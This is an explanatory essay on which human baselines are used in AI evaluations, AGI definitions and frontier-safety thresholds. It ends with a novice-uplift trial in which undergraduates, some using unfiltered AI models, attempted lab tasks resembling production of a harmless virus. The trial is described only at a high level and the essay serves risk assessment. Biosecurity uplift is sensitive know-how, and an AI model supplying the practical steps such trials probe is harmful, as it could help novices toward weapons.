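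Programmers who agree to work without AI may be out of practice. *Cyborg evals* gives the hypothetical example of a task that took an engineer 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 hours now. If the human times for METR's newest tasks were too long by the same ratio, the time horizons based on them would be 2.5 times too long, an error equal to nearly five months of progress at the current doubling time. That possibility is a good reason to record how often baseliners normally use AI.

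Without a comparison group working without AI, researchers have to infer AI's effect from output, which can be misleading. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies AI agents have made individual researchers at the company more than twice as productive. Code output rose much more than productivity because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code that wouldn't have been worth writing before.

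Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests of AI alone answer a different question, and they want to keep them. They suggest a trial on real issues from open-source software with four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working together live, and a person and AI taking turns. They would also test participants without AI before and after, to see whether working with it had improved their skills.

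For an employer, the most useful comparison in such a trial would be between AI alone and a person with AI. Suppose a developer resolves 4 issues a day alone, the AI resolves 10, and the two together resolve 12. The AI resolves more than twice as many issues as the unaided developer, but the firm would still resolve 2 fewer a day if it dismissed the developer. It should keep the developer as long as those 2 issues are worth more than a day's pay.

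## How AGI definitions and safety thresholds name a reference human

Forecasters who want to predict when AGI will arrive and developers who want to decide in advance when a model will need stronger safeguards both have to describe a level of ability before any system has reached it. They can't try out a system and see whether it does the work, as an employer can, so they usually describe a person who has that ability.

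### Who the humans are in definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify which humans. The average adult can't do most skilled jobs, so "humans" most naturally means people who do the work for a living. But outperforming them could mean beating half of them or nearly all of them.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses percentiles to make comparisons with humans more precise. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th. Skilled adults are those who have the ability in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's definition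 fits the Virtuoso level best. Someone who took "humans" in that definition to mean typical workers would put it at Competent.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, prefers the term "Minimal AGI". On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he described it as an AI that can do, at a minimum, "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had added "possibly more". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his proposed test requires a system to pass every typical human cognitive task. Teams with full access to the system would then search for weak points for months and find none. Most typical people would fail this test, so it sets a higher bar than an average-person baseline. Legg reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human thought,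 including new scientific theories and symphonies.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, uses "AGI" to mean something close to full AGI. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to *From "Three to Five Years" to "Two to Three Years"* by The Paper, a Chinese news site (2026). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", mentioned in *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), which a system would pass by coming up with general relativity from only what people knew in 1911. Almost everyone alive in 1911 would have failed it. His reference human is a composite of the best anyone has done in each field.

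In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a "well-educated adult" as the reference human. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and gave ten areas of ability 10% each. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. They call their target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", because no educated adult has the combined professional skills of all the others. Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with people's actual performance, so it is uncertain how many well-educated adults would score 100%.

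Richard Ngo's 2023 definition adds a time limit for the human experts. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time *t*. A one-minute AGI has to beat experts at what they can do in a minute, and a one-month AGI has to beat them at month-long projects. This makes AGI a matter of degree, and people who disagree about whether it is here can at least say which value of *t* they mean.

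*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses the strictest definition. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The survey fixes the professionals' performance at its 2025 level, so the baseline does not rise as people start to use better AI.

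| Definition | Reference human | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Humans", not specified further | Most economically valuable work |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median adult with the relevant skill | Most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten areas of ability, all with full marks |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Typical person | All typical cognitive tasks |
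| Hassabis's AGI | The full range of human minds | All cognitive abilities |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Most experts, given time *t* | Most cognitive tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |

### Which human and how many tasks

A definition can be strict about the person a system is compared with, the range of tasks, or both. Suppose ten kinds of task represent all cognitive work, and a system outperforms 99% of skilled people at two of them, 90% at another three and 60% at three more, but does worse than most people at the remaining two.

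This system is a Competent AGI because it beats the median skilled person at eight of ten kinds of task. It isn't an Expert AGI, since it reaches the 90th percentile at only five. It also isn't a Minimal AGI, because Legg's teams would soon find its two weak abilities. If its developer made it the best in the world at the eight tasks it already does well, it would become a Virtuoso AGI but still fail Legg's test. If the developer instead raised the two weak abilities to an ordinary standard, it might pass Legg's test while remaining a Competent AGI.

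AI meets a definition that covers every task only when its slowest-developing ability reaches the human level, so when that happens depends heavily on what counts as a task. AI had been improving at mathematics for years by the time of GPT-5, which still scored zero on storing memories. Someone who left memory out of the definition would have judged GPT-5 much closer to AGI than someone who included it, even if both were comparing it with the same educated adult.

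### People on the same scale as models

An analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab shows how much the choice of reference human matters when the tasks stay fixed. It builds on the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. This method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on a common scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. The Lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and treated each group of people as another model.

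| Group | Estimated ability | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, at the time of the analysis |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The strongest model in the Lab's database was GPT-5, at 2.81. The Lab made the forecast by drawing a straight line through the top three models at each date and extending it. The 95% confidence interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028. On technical questions, "AI has reached human level" could therefore refer to a date in 2022 or one still in the future.

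The human scores are much less certain than the interval suggests. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers' two are a leading player's 90% on GeoBench, which tests working out where pictures were taken, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's 90% on the MATH benchmark. Leading models already score above 90% on MATH, so the GeoBench score probably accounts for most of the top performers' lead. Going from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to 4.53 in October 2027 requires a gain of about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, if the top performers' true level is half a point lower or higher, the date moves by seven or eight months, which puts it outside the interval.

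Other entries also have problems. The skilled generalists score 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. That set contains only questions that specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong, so the selection explains part of the gap between the groups. One of the committee's scores is the share of difficult mathematics problems that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours. Another is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, rather than a test score.

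The Lab also had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks to get this ranking. When it included them, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Average people had taken mostly common-sense tests, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI systems, while experts had taken mostly science tests. Because average people did well on tests where models did poorly, the method rated them as more able than the experts. A single scale works for people because someone who can solve doctoral chemistry problems can almost always answer everyday questions too, but a model that solves the chemistry problems may still fail the everyday questions.

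A reader objected that the claims can't be true in any ordinary sense, because average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Lab replied that it was reporting accuracy on closed technical questions, that real experts had done worse than leading models on them, and that this doesn't mean a model can replace an expert at work. The reply justifies the numbers but not the labels. The "average human" level is based on crowdworkers answering questions such as MMLU's, which few people do for a living. "Scores above crowdworkers on science tests" would have caused less confusion than "passed average humans".

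### AGI in 2026 or in 2050

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took this as a claim that the model qualifies as AGI. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added that it no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April had already put less weight on AGI than its Charter did.

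Brockman's remark is easier to defend than Siegler allows. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, won or tied about 85% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. Models had therefore already met the Charter's standard if "humans" means a professional handing in one finished piece of work and "most work" means tasks like those in GDPval. They hadn't met it if "work" means the whole job, since Epoch AI wouldn't have accepted any of Astra's work on Epoch's own tasks without changes. Both sides can accept these results and still disagree about AGI because they can define these terms differently.

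The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100. If it did, that expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039. Skilled forecasters gave a median of 2047.

The definition explains much of the panel's late date for AGI. AGI is delayed if the best tenth of professionals stay ahead in even one occupation. The question also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. But the panel also seems to expect slower progress. In the same survey, experts gave a median date of 2030 for a model with an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 8 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that figure doubles every 3.6 months,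 as METR estimates for its 50% time horizon, it reaches 8 hours in about five months. The software forecast doesn't depend on a definition of AGI, so the late date for AGI probably reflects some pessimism about the speed of progress as well as a demanding standard.

Legg and Hassabis are both far more optimistic than the panel, and their latest forecasts look similar but use different definitions of AGI. In late November 2026, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. In October, Hassabis had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. In June he had said three to five years, according to The Paper.

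Legg is forecasting a system that does what people typically do, while Hassabis is forecasting one that covers everything the human mind can do. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI to follow Minimal AGI by three to six years. If Minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis therefore expects full AGI at least a year earlier than Legg does, unless Legg has since shortened his estimate of the gap. A chart that plotted both forecasts under "AGI" would wrongly show Legg as the more optimistic of the two.

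### Whose ability matters for safety

Safety thresholds need different reference humans for different dangers. If the danger is that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon, the important comparison is between what that person can do with the model and without it. A model with a virologist's knowledge may add little to what an experienced virologist can do, but it could help someone with a biology degree and no laboratory experience much more, and there are far more such people.

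If the worry is that AI will speed up its own development beyond human control, it hardly matters what a novice could do, because novices don't build frontier models. The comparison is with the developers' own staff. Three companies' frameworks, in the versions they published in 2025, show the difference:

| Framework | Misuse: whom the model would help | AI research: whose work it would do |
|---|---|---|
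| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | An entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | A strong mid-career research engineer, as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Actors with low to medium resources | Any team at Google that works on improving AI |

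Companies revise these documents, and a small change of wording can change the threshold substantially. Anyone hired as an "entry-level researcher at Anthropic" is already an unusually good engineer, despite the modest title. The phrase also doesn't specify how long the researcher has worked there. On the first day, they are close to the new-hire baseline. After six months, they know the code and their colleagues' plans, and a model would need to know these too in order to replace them.

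OpenAI's mid-career engineer is more senior but works as an assistant, so a model could match the engineer's effect on output without being able to do the whole job. OpenAI measures that effect against how its researchers worked in 2024, and it measures help with weapons against the tools available in 2021. Without fixed dates, each new model would be compared with what people could already do using the previous one, so small improvements could add up to the gain the threshold describes without any single model crossing it.

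A person is also a poor unit of comparison for work that software can copy. A company that automates one junior researcher can run thousands of copies at once, day and night, which would have a very different effect from hiring one more graduate. OpenAI's higher threshold for AI research therefore includes a rate of progress, defined as a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This measures the danger more directly but is harder to test in advance.

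### Why tests for novice misuse use experts

Misuse thresholds mostly concern novices, but developers often compare the model with experts. This makes sense because the fear is that the model will act as the experienced adviser that a novice who wants to make a weapon lacks. A model that beats virologists on virology questions might fill that role well. Beating the average person is weaker evidence, because the average person knows hardly any virology.

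*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that reports on new models may call a model better than the human average without defining how much expertise those humans had, and that some omit human comparisons even where they would be highly relevant. Under the standard, developers who use no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. They should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard covers only what developers report, so a company could follow it fully and still have chosen the wrong people for its baseline.

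The most useful requirement here is to say what a result rules in or out. If a model can't answer questions that virologists find routine, it probably can't replace their advice, so a low score is reassuring, provided the company tried hard to get the best out of the model and tested it without safeguards. A high score is much less conclusive, because scoring above the experts shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could get it out of the model, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand.

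### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether access to AI models improves novices' performance in biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates. The researchers gave them four hours of training in how to use AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

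The participants then worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or advice from staff. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

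Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, which was a statistically significant difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

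The researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

### Why a null result isn't proof of safety

So few people finished that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, a true doubling of the odds of success would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time. The trial is still good evidence against the very large effects that people had expected.

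The trial was easier in some ways than what real attackers would face, and harder in others. Attackers would have to obtain the materials and equipment that the laboratory supplied, and carry out the whole process, which the trial split into separate tasks. But a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask a friend for help, none of which the rules allowed. The researchers warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

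The models are also old. The trial included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 from the start, but GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. In the assembly task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Newer models may get these right, but the trial can't show whether that would be enough.

The study's most durable finding is probably that a model can beat experts on tests without giving novices a large advantage in practice. Models of that generation were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, including tests of troubleshooting, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues chose them partly for their scores. Yet participants with AI did not do much better than those without it, and their behaviour suggests why. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice has to notice which detail matters before asking about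 it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

As the weeks passed, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped.

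Expert baselines are still useful for biological risks. A trained biologist with bad intentions can ask precise questions and spot errors, so the gap between getting answers and using them in practice is much smaller than it is for a novice. A threshold for helping experts needs an expert baseline and trials with experts rather than novices.

Even when the question is whether a model helps novices, a company can't wait for a trial every time a model beats the experts. This trial finished in August 2025, and by the time its results came out the following February, the companies had released newer models. It is sensible to add safeguards because of a high score when the alternative is to release the model and find out, but a company that does this should say it is a precaution. A benchmark score can support the claim that a company can't rule out that its model helps novices, but the claim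 that the model gives novices the abilities of an expert needs evidence from novices.
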